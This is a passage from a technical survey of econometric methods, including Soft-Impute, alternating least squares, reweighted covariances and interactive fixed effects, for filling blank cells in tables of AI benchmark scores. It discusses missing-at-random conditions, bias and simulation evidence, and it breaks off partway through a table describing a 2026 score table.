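Two least-squares steps can undo much of the shrinkage. Czarnowske and Stammann trace them to *Inference for Heterogeneous Effects using Low-Rank Estimation of Factor Slopes* (2018) and take the full algorithm from a survey by Li, Fan and Liao (2020), *Recent Developments on Factor Models and its Applications in Econometric Learning*. The analyst fills the blanks with the Soft-Impute values and computes the r leading eigenvectors, which serve as preliminary capability vectors. The first step regresses each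 benchmark's reported scores on these vectors to get new benchmark weights. The second regresses each model's reported scores on the new weights to get new capability vectors. Neither regression has a penalty or uses the filled values as data.

In the example, the preliminary capabilities are in the ratio 1:2:2.24, because the 50 in the corner makes model 3 look weaker than it is. The first regression gives weights of 11.7, 23.4 and 30. The second gives model 3 a capability of 2.56, so the prediction for the blank rises from 50 to 2.56 × 30 = 77. Repeating the two regressions raises the prediction to 85 and then 88. This procedure is called alternating least squares, and analysts also use it on AI scores.

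Choi, Kwon and Liao (2023), in *Inference for Low-rank Completion without Sample Splitting*, prove that least squares after a nuclear-norm penalty gives estimates with a normal distribution in large tables. Their proof allows cells to have unequal chances of being observed and does not require the analyst to split the data between steps. Avoiding the split would help with benchmark tables, which have few scores.

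Czarnowske and Stammann say that the penalty ν must exceed a multiple of the larger of √N and √T, so that it is above the noise's largest singular value. A capability that affects only a few benchmarks may have a singular value below ν. Soft-Impute would then remove it along with the noise, and the regressions would have to recover it from preliminary vectors that barely reflect it. Soft-Impute's main advantage over EM filling is speed on very large panels, which matters little for a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

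### Estimation from complete blocks

Repeated filling is unnecessary if some models have scores on every benchmark and some benchmarks have scores for every model. Bai and Ng (2019), in *Matrix Completion, Counterfactuals, and Factor Analysis of Missing Data*, estimate the factor model from these two blocks, each of which is complete. (They call the blocks TALL and WIDE, but their tables have units as columns, so the shapes are the other way round in a score table.)

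The method takes three steps, which in the nine-score table go as follows.

1. Models 1 and 2 have all three scores. Principal components of their rows give weights for every benchmark, 0.46, 0.93 and 1.39, and capabilities of 21.6 and 43.2 for the two models.
2. Benchmarks 1 and 2 have scores for all three models. Principal components of their columns give capabilities for every model, 15.8, 31.6 and 47.4.
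3. The two sets of capabilities are on different scales, but models 1 and 2 appear in both. Regressing their capabilities from the first step on those from the second gives a conversion factor of 1.37. Model 3's capability becomes 47.4 × 1.37 = 64.8, and its predicted score on benchmark 3 is 64.8 × 1.39 = 90.

With several capabilities, the conversion factor becomes an r × r matrix, which also corrects for a difference in rotation. The method uses no iteration, starting value or penalty. It recovers 90 exactly because the scores contain no error.

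When they do, the accuracy of a filled cell depends on the size of the complete blocks, not the size of the whole table. The prediction for model i on benchmark t carries over errors from the complete models' scores on t, which average out as the number of complete models N_o grows. It also carries over errors from model i's scores on the complete benchmarks, which average out as their number T_o grows. Bai and Ng also consider a second pass, in which the analyst fills the blanks and then computes the principal components of the whole table. In simulations with 200 units, 200 periods and two factors, the second pass always reduced the error. The lowest squared correlation between estimated and true values among the cells they examined rose from 0.81 to 0.86.

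When Bai and Ng re-estimated the factors from the filled table in those simulations, raw data always gave smaller errors than standardised data. They suggest that a mean and standard deviation computed from only a few observations add noise. If the same holds for benchmarks, standardising a column with five reported scores could make the estimates worse.

The method suits tables whose blanks form a block, such as a panel in which a group of countries began collecting data late. Bai and Ng assume nothing about why cells are blank, but N_o and T_o must be large. Even a few scattered blanks can leave almost no complete rows. If 5 per cent of the cells in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks were blank at random, the expected number of models with no blanks would be about 0.09. The public table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled has a far higher share of blank cells.

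An analyst could apply the method to a smaller table chosen to have complete rows and columns, but this would discard most of the data. The two blocks must also share the same capabilities. Bai and Ng give an example in which one factor drives the complete units and another drives the remaining units, so the complete units do not help predict the others. In a score table, complete rows that came only from models without image input would provide little information about the weights of image benchmarks.

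### Covariances from shared benchmarks

Xiong and Pelger go back to eigenvectors but change the matrix. For each pair of models i and j, they average the products of the scores over Q_ij, the set of benchmarks that both models have taken:

Σ̃_ij = (1/|Q_ij|) Σ_{t∈Q_ij} y_it y_jt

The leading eigenvectors of this matrix give the capability vectors. Regressing each benchmark's reported scores on these vectors then gives the benchmark weights, and the products λ_i'f_t fill the blank cells.

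Dividing by |Q_ij|, the number of shared benchmarks, matters because putting zeros in the blanks and dividing every sum by T would make models with many blanks look weak. Xiong and Pelger work through a case in which one group of units has no data after period T_0, and filling the blanks with zeros shrinks that group's estimated loadings by a factor of √(T_0/T). If half of a group's benchmarks were blank, its models would look about 29 per cent less capable than they are.

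Reweighting improves the estimates in the nine-score table but does not fully correct them. With a zero in the blank, the estimated capabilities are in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1.55. With the reweighted matrix, they are 1 : 2 : 2.18, and the prediction for the blank is 65. Since the scores contain no error, the remaining shortfall comes from averaging over different benchmarks. The averages for models 1 and 2 include benchmark 3, which has the largest weight, while every average that involves model 3 omits it.

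Such differences even out if there are many benchmarks and the blanks are unrelated to the benchmark weights. Xiong and Pelger assume this. They allow blanks to depend on the loadings but not on the factors. (If rows and columns swap roles, the reverse holds.) They do not have to model how the blanks depend on the loadings, which is a considerable advantage if weaker models have fewer reported scores. But if blanks are also more common on the benchmarks with the largest weights, the averages will differ systematically, as they do in the example.

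Even when the assumption holds, averaging over different benchmarks adds uncertainty. In the case with the group of late blanks, Xiong and Pelger find that the variance of √T(λ̃_i − λ_i), where λ̃_i is the estimate, contains the term 2λ_i²(T − T_0)/T_0, which remains even if the scores have no error. With 133 benchmarks, half of them blank for the group, this term alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 12 per cent of a model's capability. The calculation is for one factor with values normally distributed around zero, so it is only a rough guide for benchmarks.

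In simulations by Xiong and Pelger, their estimator and the block method performed similarly when the blanks formed a block, and theirs did better when the blanks were scattered or depended on the loadings. *Constructing High Frequency Economic Indicators by Imputation* (2023) describes the Xiong-Pelger estimator as robust to various missing-data mechanisms but less efficient. The estimator also needs every pair of models to share a good number of benchmarks, because a pair with none has no entry in the matrix.

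Duan, Pelger and Xiong (2024), in *Causal Inference for Large Dimensional Non-Stationary Panels*, extend the approach to tables with a separate level for each row and column:

y_it = μ + α_i + ξ_t + λ_i'f_t + e_it

In a score table, α_i would be model i's general level and ξ_t the general level of scores on benchmark t. The procedure first estimates ξ_t as a weighted average of the scores on the benchmark. It then subtracts these estimates from the scores and estimates α_i as the average of what is left in model i's row. Finally, it subtracts α_i as well and applies the reweighted covariance method to the remainder.

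The weights matter because the models with scores on a benchmark may not be typical. If mostly strong models report a hard benchmark, a plain average makes it look easier than it is. When the chance of observing each cell is known, Duan and colleagues weight each observed value by the inverse of that chance. When the chance is unknown but is the product of a unit term and a period term, they replace it with the share of periods in which the unit is observed. A model that reported 20 per cent of the benchmarks would then count four times as much in a benchmark's average as one that reported 80 per cent. If units only drop out, or only join, the method averages over the units with complete data.

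This allows blanks to depend on the row's level, the column's level and the loadings. That would suit score tables, where old models are rarely tested on the hardest new benchmarks. But the version with unknown observation chances also requires that whether a unit is observed in one period is unrelated to whether it is observed in distant periods. Benchmarks have no natural order, and a developer usually chooses a whole list of them at once, so this condition is doubtful for score tables.

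### Covariates and convergence

When the analyst also wants to estimate β, such as the effect of tools on scores, the procedure in the appendix to Bai's 2009 paper alternates between the same two steps as on a complete table, but fills the blank cells by EM each time it computes the principal components. It starts from random values, and Bai did not prove that it converges.

Su, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Inference for Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, supplied one for a version that differs only in its starting point. If the first estimates of β, the loadings and the factors are consistent, then in large panels each round brings β closer to a fixed solution β̂:

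‖β^(k+1) − β̂‖ < ψ‖β^(k) − β̂‖

for some ψ between 0 and 1, where β^(k) is the estimate after round k. In the complete table with tool use, where each round closed two thirds of the distance to 6, ψ was in effect one third. The solution β̂ is itself consistent, so the procedure ends near the truth.

Close to the true values, once a penalty has fixed the rotation, the error surface is shaped like a single bowl with almost constant curvature. The proof works because alternating between two sets of parameters on such a surface always leads toward the bottom. Su and colleagues show that this remains true for two kinds of blanks, provided the blanks are unrelated to the errors. In the first, each cell's chance of being observed stays above some positive minimum and may depend on the loadings and factors. In the second, fixed shares of the rows and columns are complete.

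The starting estimate only has to be consistent, however slowly it converges as the table grows, so an analyst can choose one that is easy to compute. For scattered blanks, Su and colleagues use a nuclear-norm estimate, which is biased but solves a convex problem. A biased start can be good enough. In the nine-score table, Soft-Impute's value of 50 is a poor prediction, but it is well inside the range of starting values from which EM filling reaches 90. For blanks in a block, Su and colleagues start from the complete data.

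The theorem does not specify how close to the truth the starting point must be in a table of a given size, because the proof describes the region only as "small but fixed". It concerns β and the outer loop, and assumes that each inner filling has reached its optimum. A plain score table has no covariates, so only the inner loop is left, and the theorem does not cover it. Su and colleagues' curvature result also covers the loadings and factors, which suggests that filling from a good start should work for such a table too.

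Su and colleagues also estimate the number of factors when there are blanks, by counting how many singular values of the nuclear-norm estimate exceed a threshold. In their simulations, this method needed more data when the chance of a blank was related to the factors and loadings. If score tables have blanks of that kind, analysts may find it harder to tell how many capabilities to fit.

Czarnowske and Stammann solve the same problem without the outer loop. For each trial value of β, they fill in the table with EM or with Soft-Impute and its correction, then sum all but the r largest eigenvalues, as Moon and Weidner do for complete tables. A standard optimiser searches for the β that minimises this sum. They start the search at the β that minimises the nuclear norm of the residual table, which contains each reported score minus x_it'β and zeros in the blank cells. Finding this starting value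 is again a convex problem. They expect the convergence result of Su and colleagues to carry over to their method but do not prove it.

Two R packages implement most of these methods. InteractiveEffects, by Czarnowske and Stammann, implements their own methods, including both ways of filling the blanks. The xtife package, which Chen (2026) documents in *Interactive Fixed Effects Estimator for Panel Data*, follows Su and colleagues and runs EM filling inside the loop for β. By default, it starts from an ordinary regression, which may not be consistent if the covariates are related to the capabilities. Su and colleagues recommend the nuclear-norm start, which users have to select themselves.

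## What missing at random has to mean

Methods for filling in missing scores run on almost any table, but the theorems behind them hold only if the scores are missing for certain kinds of reasons. Economists and statisticians often call this requirement "missing at random", a phrase with several meanings. Only some of them allow developers to test strong models more often than weak ones, and none allows a developer to withhold a score because it was lower than the model's capability would predict.

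### Four definitions

Scores are missing completely at random if the reporting indicators are unrelated to the capability vectors, the benchmark weights and the errors. This would happen if a developer chose the benchmarks for each release at random. Xiong and Pelger write the simplest version as P(d_it = 1) = p, which gives every cell the same chance of being reported.

The statistician Donald Rubin gave a looser definition of missing at random in 1976. The pattern of blanks may depend on the reported data but, given these, not on the missing values:

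P(D | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(D | Y_obs)

Here D is the full table of reporting indicators, Y_obs contains the reported scores, and Y_mis contains the scores that would fill the blank cells. A developer may, for example, decide whether to run another test based on a score it has already published.

Conditionally random missingness puts the unobserved capabilities and weights where Rubin has the reported scores:

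P(d_it = 1 | λ_i, f_t, e_it) = P(d_it = 1 | λ_i, f_t)

Selection on the error means that this equation fails. Among equally capable models, those with higher errors on a benchmark are then either more or less likely to have a published score on it.

Even when scores are missing at random given capability, the missing scores can differ greatly from the reported ones. On benchmark 3 of the nine-score table, suppose again that models of capability 3 score 80 or 100 with equal chance, and that models of capability 2 score 50 or 70 with equal chance. The two groups are the same size. Developers publish 90 per cent of the stronger models' scores and 30 per cent of the weaker models' scores, regardless of the error. The published scores then average 82.5, while the unpublished ones would average 63.75. Within each group, however, the published scores still have the correct average, 90 for capability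 3 and 60 for capability 2.

These blanks are not missing at random in Rubin's sense. Two models can have the same reported scores even though one is weaker and was lucky. If the weaker model's developer knows this and leaves a cell blank, the blank is evidence that the missing score is lower than we would predict from the reported scores. The violation of Rubin's condition becomes smaller when each model has many reported scores, because those scores then almost determine its capability.

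Blanks can also satisfy Rubin's condition and still distort a capability estimate. Suppose a model's expected score is 50 on each of two benchmarks, with an error of +10 or −10 on each. The developer always publishes the first score and runs the second test only if the first score was 40. Half the time, the model has a single score of 60. The other half, it has a 40 and a second score that averages 50, so its reported scores average 45. Across many such models, the mean of these per-model averages is 52.5, which is 2.5 points too high. The decision to run the second test depended only on a published score, as Rubin's definition allows, but that score contained an error.

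Rubin's condition suits analysts who assume a probability distribution for the capabilities and maximise the likelihood of the reported scores. Interactive fixed effects treat each capability as an unknown number with no distribution, so missing at random has to be a condition on the errors.

Economists' terminology makes this difference hard to see. Czarnowske and Stammann describe conditionally random missingness as "a conditional missing-at-random assumption". Su and colleagues work with nearly the same condition and call it "random missing" in their text, but their keywords include "Missing Not At Random". The keyword is reasonable because the chance of a blank may be related to the missing value. But their main theorem does not cover scores withheld because they were disappointing, and a reader who knows Rubin's terms could conclude from the keyword that it also covers those.

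### Conditions for unbalanced panels

Both papers study the regression with covariates. Czarnowske and Stammann start from Moon and Weidner's 2017 theorem for complete tables. The theorem assumes that the number of factors is known, that the errors average zero given the factors and the covariates so far, and that the factors do not fully absorb the covariates. Czarnowske and Stammann then add conditions on the blanks, conditional on the true capability vectors and benchmark weights. Applying these conditions to AI scores is again an inference.

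The central condition is that d_it is independent of e_it. Czarnowske and Stammann also require d_it to be independent of x_it. If x_it records tool use, this rules out developers favouring scores obtained with tools, except to the extent that capability and benchmark explain the preference. Su and colleagues allow reporting to depend on covariates, which would suit score tables better.

Su and colleagues' condition is stricter in another respect. It requires reporting to be independent of every error in the table, which excludes a developer who runs a second test after a disappointing first one. One of their examples seems to break this rule, since it lets reporting depend on the previous period's outcome, which contains that period's error. Czarnowske and Stammann state the condition only for the error in the same cell, but their bias formulas treat the reporting of two cells as independent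 of the errors in both, so the formulas appear to rely on the stricter condition too.

Czarnowske and Stammann note that full independence could be weakened to a condition on averages, which would let reporting be related to the spread of the errors as long as their mean stayed at zero. For instance, a developer could avoid benchmarks on which its model's results vary a lot between runs, provided it decided before seeing the result.

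Each cell must also have some chance of holding a score, and in both papers this chance has to stay above a fixed positive minimum for every model and benchmark. Duan and colleagues, who make the same assumption, explain that it avoids extrapolation, because the reported cells must contain enough information to learn the structure behind the blank ones. If weak models have a 5 per cent chance of a score on a hard benchmark, a large table will contain some examples of how weak models do on it. If the chance is zero, predictions for those cells rest entirely on the assumption that the factor model holds for them too.

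The theorems allow reporting decisions in the same row to be related, but only weakly. Czarnowske and Stammann limit the total dependence between one cell's indicator and the others in its row, and Su and colleagues limit an average of the same kind. Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin for each release and publishes either every score or none. The covariance between any two indicators in the row is then 0.25. Over 133 benchmarks, one indicator's covariances with the row, including its own variance, add up to about 33. The theorems rule out this kind of dependence because the sum grows with every benchmark added to the table. They allow the developer to toss a separate coin for each group of five related benchmarks, because the sum is then 1.25 however many groups there are.

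Su and colleagues need a still stronger condition for their starting estimate when blanks are scattered. Given the capabilities, weights and covariates, whether one cell is blank must be independent of whether the others are. Duan and colleagues put no general limit on how blanks in the same row depend on each other.

All three papers require the rows to be independent of each other, given the capabilities and the weights or levels that reporting may depend on. This would fail if a developer used one list of benchmarks for a whole family of models, or added a benchmark to its releases because a competitor had just reported it. Czarnowske and Stammann also assume that the errors are independent between rows, which is doubtful for models trained on the same data, since a leaked test could raise all their scores together.

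Some patterns of missing scores are easier to treat as fixed than as random. A text-only model has no image scores for a known reason, so assigning a probability to each blank would be artificial. For fixed patterns, Czarnowske and Stammann require that each row and each column keep a positive share of its cells observed as the table grows. Su and colleagues require a fixed share of rows and a fixed share of columns to be complete, but place no restriction on the other cells. The capabilities must also vary enough among the complete rows, and the weights enough among the complete columns, to reveal every factor.

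Treating the pattern of missing scores as fixed doesn't remove the problem of selection on the error. Su and colleagues still require the errors in the observed cells to average zero. If developers have withheld their disappointing scores, the observed errors will average above zero.

### Why selection on capability does no harm

Under these conditions, Czarnowske and Stammann show that the estimate β̂ has the limit

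√(NT)(β̂ − β) + κW⁻¹B₁ + κ⁻¹W⁻¹B₂ + κW⁻¹B₃ → N(0, W⁻¹ΩW⁻¹)

where N/T approaches κ². W measures how much the covariates still vary in the reported cells once the factors have explained what they can, and Ω weights the same variation by the squared errors. The three B terms are biases. Dividing by √(NT) makes them vanish as the table grows, so β̂ approaches β. Su and colleagues prove a similar result and state that it holds even if reporting is correlated with f_t and λ_i.

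The reason is easiest to see in a single cell of a table without covariates. Let p_it be the chance that the cell holds a score, σ_it² the variance of its error, and m any trial value for λ_i'f_t. The cell's expected contribution to the squared error is

E[d_it(y_it − m)² | λ_i, f_t] = p_it[σ_it² + (λ_i'f_t − m)²]

For any positive p_it, this is smallest when m equals λ_i'f_t. The chance of reporting changes the cell's weight in the fit but not the best value of m. If p_it is zero, the cell contributes nothing, whatever m is.

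When selection depends on the error, the reported errors have a nonzero average, b_it. The term in the inner brackets becomes λ_i'f_t + b_it − m, so the best value for the cell moves to λ_i'f_t + b_it. If a model is equally likely to score 80 or 100 and developers publish only scores of 100, b_it is 10. The factor model cannot separate these 10 points from capability without other evidence.

The argument also depends on having the right factors in the regression. Su and colleagues give the example of workers whose wages and decisions to work both depend on their personal characteristics and the state of the economy. A regression with only a fixed level for each worker leaves part of this common cause in the error, so the estimate of β is inconsistent. The interactive term λ_i'f_t moves the common cause out of the error. The same problem could arise in a score table if an analyst fits only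 one capability and developers of strong coding models report more coding benchmarks. Without a factor for coding, the coding advantage becomes part of e_it, and reporting depends on it. With a second capability in the regression, the same missing scores could be conditionally random.

Simpler ways of controlling for the factors can fail here. Pesaran's 2006 method, common correlated effects, uses the average of each variable across units as a proxy for the factors. Su and colleagues point out that these averages lose their stable relation to the factors when the set of units being averaged changes between periods in a way that depends on the loadings. The average reported score on a benchmark has the same weakness when used to measure the benchmark's difficulty.

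### The cost of uneven reporting

The first bias term, B₁, arises only when covariates respond to earlier errors. The other two appear in complete tables when the error variance differs across rows or columns. In a table with blanks, they are generally nonzero even if every error has the same variance.

Uneven reporting has this effect because B₂ depends on the total error variance in each row's reported cells. In a complete table with equal variances, every row has the same total, and the parts of the bias cancel when summed over the table. If one model has 80 reported scores and another has 20, the first row's total is four times the second's, so the parts no longer cancel. B₃ is calculated the same way for columns.

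Su and colleagues work out when the cancellation still holds. With uncorrelated errors of equal variance, the bias of order 1/T disappears if each model has the same chance of having a score on every benchmark, even if that chance differs between models. The bias of order 1/N disappears if all models have the same chance of having a score on a given benchmark. Neither bias would disappear in a table where some models have far more scores than others and some benchmarks have far more than others.

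The biases also grow as cells go missing. Czarnowske and Stammann show that the bias from B₁ and B₃ is inversely proportional to the average number of scores per row, and the bias from B₂ to the average number per column. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's public table has about 31 scores per model and 20 per benchmark. If nothing else changed, these terms would be about 4.3 times as large as in a complete table of the same size. The standard error of β̂ would only about double, so the bias would be about twice as large relative to the standard error. In simulations, Su and colleagues found that the bias tended to be larger when reporting was related to the factors and loadings.

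Both papers give formulas for subtracting these biases, as Bai did for complete tables. The formulas have to use the actual pattern of blanks. The split-panel jackknife, a popular shortcut for complete panels, estimates the bias by comparing the full panel with its halves. Su and colleagues warn that it may not work here, because blanks usually make the halves differ.

The corrections assume that rows are independent, since rows have no natural order that would show which errors are related. Benchmarks have no natural order either, so correcting for related errors is hard across both rows and benchmarks. The corrections address only the bias from estimating many capabilities and weights at once, not the bias from selection on the error.

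### From β to the capability vectors

Most of these guarantees are for β, while capability analysts want λ_i. The theory of plain factor models, which have no covariates, covers λ_i directly but usually restricts the blanks more. Jin, Miao and Su (2021), in *On factor models with random missing*, derived the limiting distributions of factors and loadings estimated by EM filling. Their assumptions are the narrowest in this comparison:

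| | What blanks may depend on | What the theory gives for capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Nothing, since every cell has the same chance | A limiting distribution for each model |
| Xiong and Pelger | Capability vectors or benchmark weights, but not both | A limiting distribution for each model |
| Su and colleagues | Capability vectors, benchmark weights and covariates | A rate for the average error over all models |
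| Czarnowske and Stammann | Capability vectors and benchmark weights | No separate result, since the theorem is for β |

Jin and colleagues also show that replacing the blanks with zeros gives consistent estimates of the factors and loadings. This works because every cell has the same chance of being observed, so the zeros shrink the whole table by the same proportion on average and the models keep their relative positions. If the chances differed, models with many blanks would again look too weak.

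Xiong and Pelger's reweighting avoids this, and they prove that each estimated loading is approximately normal in large panels. But blanks can make the factor estimates converge more slowly. In a complete panel, adding units makes the estimate of f_t more precise as long as there are enough periods. When blanks are not completely random, the smaller dimension of the panel limits how fast the error shrinks. Adding hundreds of models to a table with ten benchmarks would therefore not give precise estimates of the benchmark weights.

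Their restriction is serious for score tables, because the decision to skip a test plausibly depends on both the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Su and colleagues allow it to depend on both. They prove that, up to a rotation, the root-mean-square errors of the estimated loadings and factors shrink in proportion to the larger of 1/√N and 1/√T. This is encouraging for a capability scale as a whole, but less so for any one model, because an average can hide a large error. If 83 capabilities were off by 0.1 and one by 1, the root-mean-square error would still be only about 0.15. Su and colleagues refer to a companion paper by Su and Wang for a discussion of the same missing patterns in plain factor models.

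What happens to one model is clearest if the benchmark weights are already known. Least squares then estimates its capability by a regression on its own reported scores, with the error

λ̂_i − λ_i = (Σ_t d_it f_t f_t')⁻¹ Σ_t d_it f_t e_it

If scores are missing conditionally at random, and reporting is independent of errors in other cells, the right-hand side averages zero, so choosing benchmarks by capability and weight causes no bias. The choice still affects precision. In the nine-score table, the squared weights of the three benchmarks are 100, 400 and 900. If the errors have equal variance, losing benchmark 1 raises the variance of the capability estimate by about 8 per cent, while losing benchmark 3 multiplies it by 2.8. If developers skip the benchmarks that distinguish most sharply between models, the estimate is less precise than an analyst would expect from the number of remaining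 scores.

Selection on the error is worse for λ_i than for β because all the errors in the formula come from one row. If a single developer withholds disappointing scores, the other models in the table dilute the effect on β, but not the effect on the estimated capabilities of that developer's models.

Another difference concerns the fixed patterns of missing scores that Czarnowske and Stammann allow. If half the models have scores only on the first half of the benchmarks, and the other half only on the rest, every row and column is half full, so the condition on shares holds. Both groups can help to estimate β, because it has the same value in each. But their capabilities have separate scales, because doubling all the capabilities in one group and halving the weights of its benchmarks leaves every reported score unchanged. An analyst could get a good estimate of the effect of tools from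 this table and still be unable to compare the capabilities of models in different groups.

Weighting is another option when an analyst can model the chances of reporting. *Estimation of Semiparametric Factor Models with Missing Data* (2025) weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of being observed. This estimates the factors consistently even if the number of periods is fixed, though the missing entries increase the variance of the estimates. Xiong and Pelger offer a weighted version of their own method, which is generally less precise than the unweighted one but can be more robust if part of the model is wrong. In both cases the weights correct for who reports what, but they can't correct for reporting that depends on the error unless the modeled chances take the error into account.

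### Four hypothetical blanks

Suppose a developer does not run a small model on a very hard mathematics test because everyone expects it to fail. Whether the score is missing depends on the model's capability and the benchmark's weights, so it can be missing at random conditional on those, but it isn't missing completely at random. Xiong and Pelger's theory doesn't cover this case because the missingness depends on both at once. If some weak models have scores on the test, the estimators of Su and colleagues can in principle use them. If none do, an analyst has to extrapolate from strong models, and a linear factor model may predict a score below zero.

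Why a developer left a score blank matters more than whether the test was run. Even without running a test, a developer may be able to predict part of its error. They can expect a score above what the model's general capability implies if they trained it on problems resembling the benchmark's, and a score below that if they know it handles the answer format badly. If they use this knowledge to choose which tests to run, the blanks depend on the error even though they never saw a disappointing score.

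A text-only model has no scores on image benchmarks because it cannot take the tests. These blanks are unrelated to luck, but the theory for random blanks still does not apply because the chance of a score is zero. Suppose the factor model has one capability for text and another for images, and text benchmarks have no weight on the image capability. The matrix Σ_t d_it f_t f_t' for the text-only model then has a row and a column of zeros, so the regression for its capabilities has no unique solution. Its text capability can still be estimated, but any number an algorithm reports for its image capability comes from the starting value or a penalty.

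Treating the pattern of missing scores as fixed helps only if the complete columns include benchmarks that depend on image skill, as Su and colleagues' condition on the factors requires. But a complete column includes scores for text-only models, so it cannot be a test of images. The practical choice is to leave the image capability of these models undefined, or to record a score of zero if the question is what users can do with the model today.

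A blank looks harmless when the benchmark is newer than the model, since no developer could have reported the score at launch. Newer models tend to be stronger and newer benchmarks harder, so these blanks are related to capabilities and weights. Conditionally random missingness allows that. In panel data, this resembles a staggered pattern, in which units drop out at different times. Su and colleagues cover that pattern if some rows and some columns are complete. To meet that condition, a score table would need some old benchmarks that developers still run on every new model, and some models with scores on every benchmark. If developers also stop running old benchmarks, the reported cells form a diagonal band with no complete rows or columns.

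Dates can also connect the blanks to the errors. Benchmarks that existed before a model's training may have leaked into its training data, but later ones cannot have. Reported scores for new models on old benchmarks may therefore be inflated, while the blank cells, for old models on new benchmarks, would have been free of this inflation. Adding the age gap as a covariate would not solve the problem. The gap is the model's date minus the benchmark's date, which is a row term plus a column term, so the factors can absorb its effect, which could then be mistaken for capability.

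The last blank is a disappointing score that the developer withheld. If "disappointing" means lower than the model's capability predicts, the developer is selecting on the error, which violates the conditions set by Rubin, by Czarnowske and Stammann, and by Su and colleagues.

Developers may instead publish a score only if it is higher than a rival's. Such a rule selects on the error when a model's expected score is close enough to the rival's for the error to determine which is higher. Suppose the stronger models score 80 or 100 and the weaker ones score 50 or 70. If the rival scored 75, the stronger models' scores are always published and the weaker models' never are, whatever the errors. If the rival scored 85, only the 100s are published, and the stronger models' published scores are on average 10 points too high.

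## How many scores and how much overlap the estimates need

The theorems on missing scores are about tables that grow without limit. A real table may have too few scores for the theorems to be a good guide, or too little overlap to put all its models on one scale, even if developers never withhold a score because of its error. Simulations roughly indicate the size needed, because researchers who generate their own data know the true values. The simulations below imitate economic panels, so applying their figures to benchmarks is an inference.

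### Simulated panels with missing periods

Czarnowske and Stammann simulated panels in which each outcome depends on the previous period's outcome, one factor and an error:

y_it = βy_i(t−1) + λ_i f_t + e_it

They removed none, 20 per cent or 40 per cent of the observations. To remove observations, they kept only half of the periods, in one unbroken stretch, for each of the units with the lowest loadings. Whether an observation is missing therefore depends on λ_i but not on the errors, as if weak models had scores on half as many benchmarks as strong ones. Each period had data for an average of 100 units, and each unit for an average of 5 to 80 periods.

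They then tested, at the 5 per cent level, whether β equals its true value. A reliable test rejects the true value in about 5 per cent of simulated panels. With β = 0.3, the rejection rates over 1,000 panels were:

| Observed periods per unit | Nothing missing | 20% missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.9% | 49.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 19.7% | 21.1% |
| 20 | 9.1% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| 40 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 7.7% |
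| 80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.4% |

With five periods, the test rejects the true value of β about half the time. The estimate of β is 15 to 21 per cent too low even after the bias correction, and the calculated standard errors are less than half the estimate's actual spread. With 20 periods, the remaining bias is about 3 per cent and the standard errors are nearly right. More persistent outcomes need longer panels. With β = 0.9, the test still rejects the true value about 21 per cent of the time at 20 periods, and 5 to 7 per cent at 80.

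The share of missing data hardly matters in these simulations, partly because Czarnowske and Stammann enlarged the panel as they removed more of it, which kept the average numbers of observations per unit and per period the same. A panel with an average of 20 observed periods per unit spans 20 periods if it is complete and about 33 if 40 per cent is missing. This suggests judging a score table by its numbers of scores per model and per benchmark rather than by its percentage of blanks. The simulated blanks were also spread fairly evenly. With 40 per cent missing, even the units with the fewest observations had 83 per cent of the average number.

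These figures are all about β, so they do not give a minimum number of benchmarks for measuring one model's capability. Part of the problem in short panels also comes from using the previous outcome as a covariate, and a score table has no previous outcome.

The results on the number of factors are closer to what a capability analyst needs. Czarnowske and Stammann filled the blanks with zeros, divided the table by the share of observed cells, and applied six methods for choosing the number of factors when the true number was one. With β = 0.3 and 20 observed periods per unit, the criterion of Bai and Ng given earlier gave an average of 1.5 to 2.5 factors, depending on the missing share, while the eigenvalue-ratio method gave 0.8 to 1.0. With 40 periods, both were almost always right. But with β = 0.9, the Bai–Ng criterion still gave more than three factors on average at 80 periods, while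 the eigenvalue-ratio method again came very close to one. If a typical column of a benchmark table has 20 scores, an analyst could easily find a second capability that does not exist.

### Reporting that depends on the expected score

Su and colleagues simulated panels with two factors and made the chance of observing a cell equal to Φ(λ_i'f_t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cell has a 98 per cent chance of being observed if the factors contribute 2 to it, 50 per cent if they contribute 0, and 2 per cent if they contribute −2. In a score table, this would mean that developers mostly report benchmarks on which they expect their models to do well, and that reporting does not depend on the error. Su and colleagues compared this pattern with random blanks, units that have data only every third period, and units that drop out at different dates.

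In panels of 100 units and 25 periods without a lagged outcome, Su and colleagues found the correct number of factors 87 per cent of the time when the chance that an entry was missing depended on the factors and loadings. With 100 periods, this rose to 99 per cent. Under the other three patterns of missing data, they found the correct number every time, even with 25 periods.

The fitted values λ_i'f_t were also less accurate. Their root-mean-square errors, in the same panels, were:

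| Units and periods | Random blanks | Selection on factors and loadings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 25 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 100 and 50 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 200 and 100 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Some of the difference comes from having less data. The selection rule leaves half of the cells blank on average, while the random blanks cover 30 per cent. Since errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations, this alone would raise the error from 0.44 to about 0.52, but the error under selection is 0.70. That error also rises between 50 and 100 periods, when it should fall. One possible reason is that some cells have almost no chance of being observed, which the theorem of Su and colleagues assumes does not happen, so a few very poor predictions could dominate the average.

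Only some of Su and colleagues' results show the larger bias in β that they report under such selection. In the panels with 25 periods and no lagged outcome, a coefficient whose true value was 1 had a bias of −0.011 under selection and −0.014 with random blanks. The correction worked less well under selection, removing only about an eighth of the bias. In panels with a lagged outcome, where the true coefficient was 0.3, the bias was −0.038 under selection and −0.026 with random blanks. It was −0.045 when units dropped out at different dates, much as old models are missing from new benchmarks. After correction, 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value 75 per cent of the time under selection and 68 per cent of the time with staggered dropout. With 100 units and 100 periods, they contained it 93 to 96 per cent of the time for every pattern of missing data.

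### The size of a real score table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a pool of 188 models and 316 benchmarks in May 2026. They merged near-duplicates and then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left the 84 by 133 table described earlier. They also tried stricter filters, and in August 2026 they released a larger table built with the same minimums:

| Table | Models and benchmarks | Cells with a score | Scores per model | Scores per benchmark |
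|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, whole pool | 188 and 316 | 7.6% | 24 | 14 |
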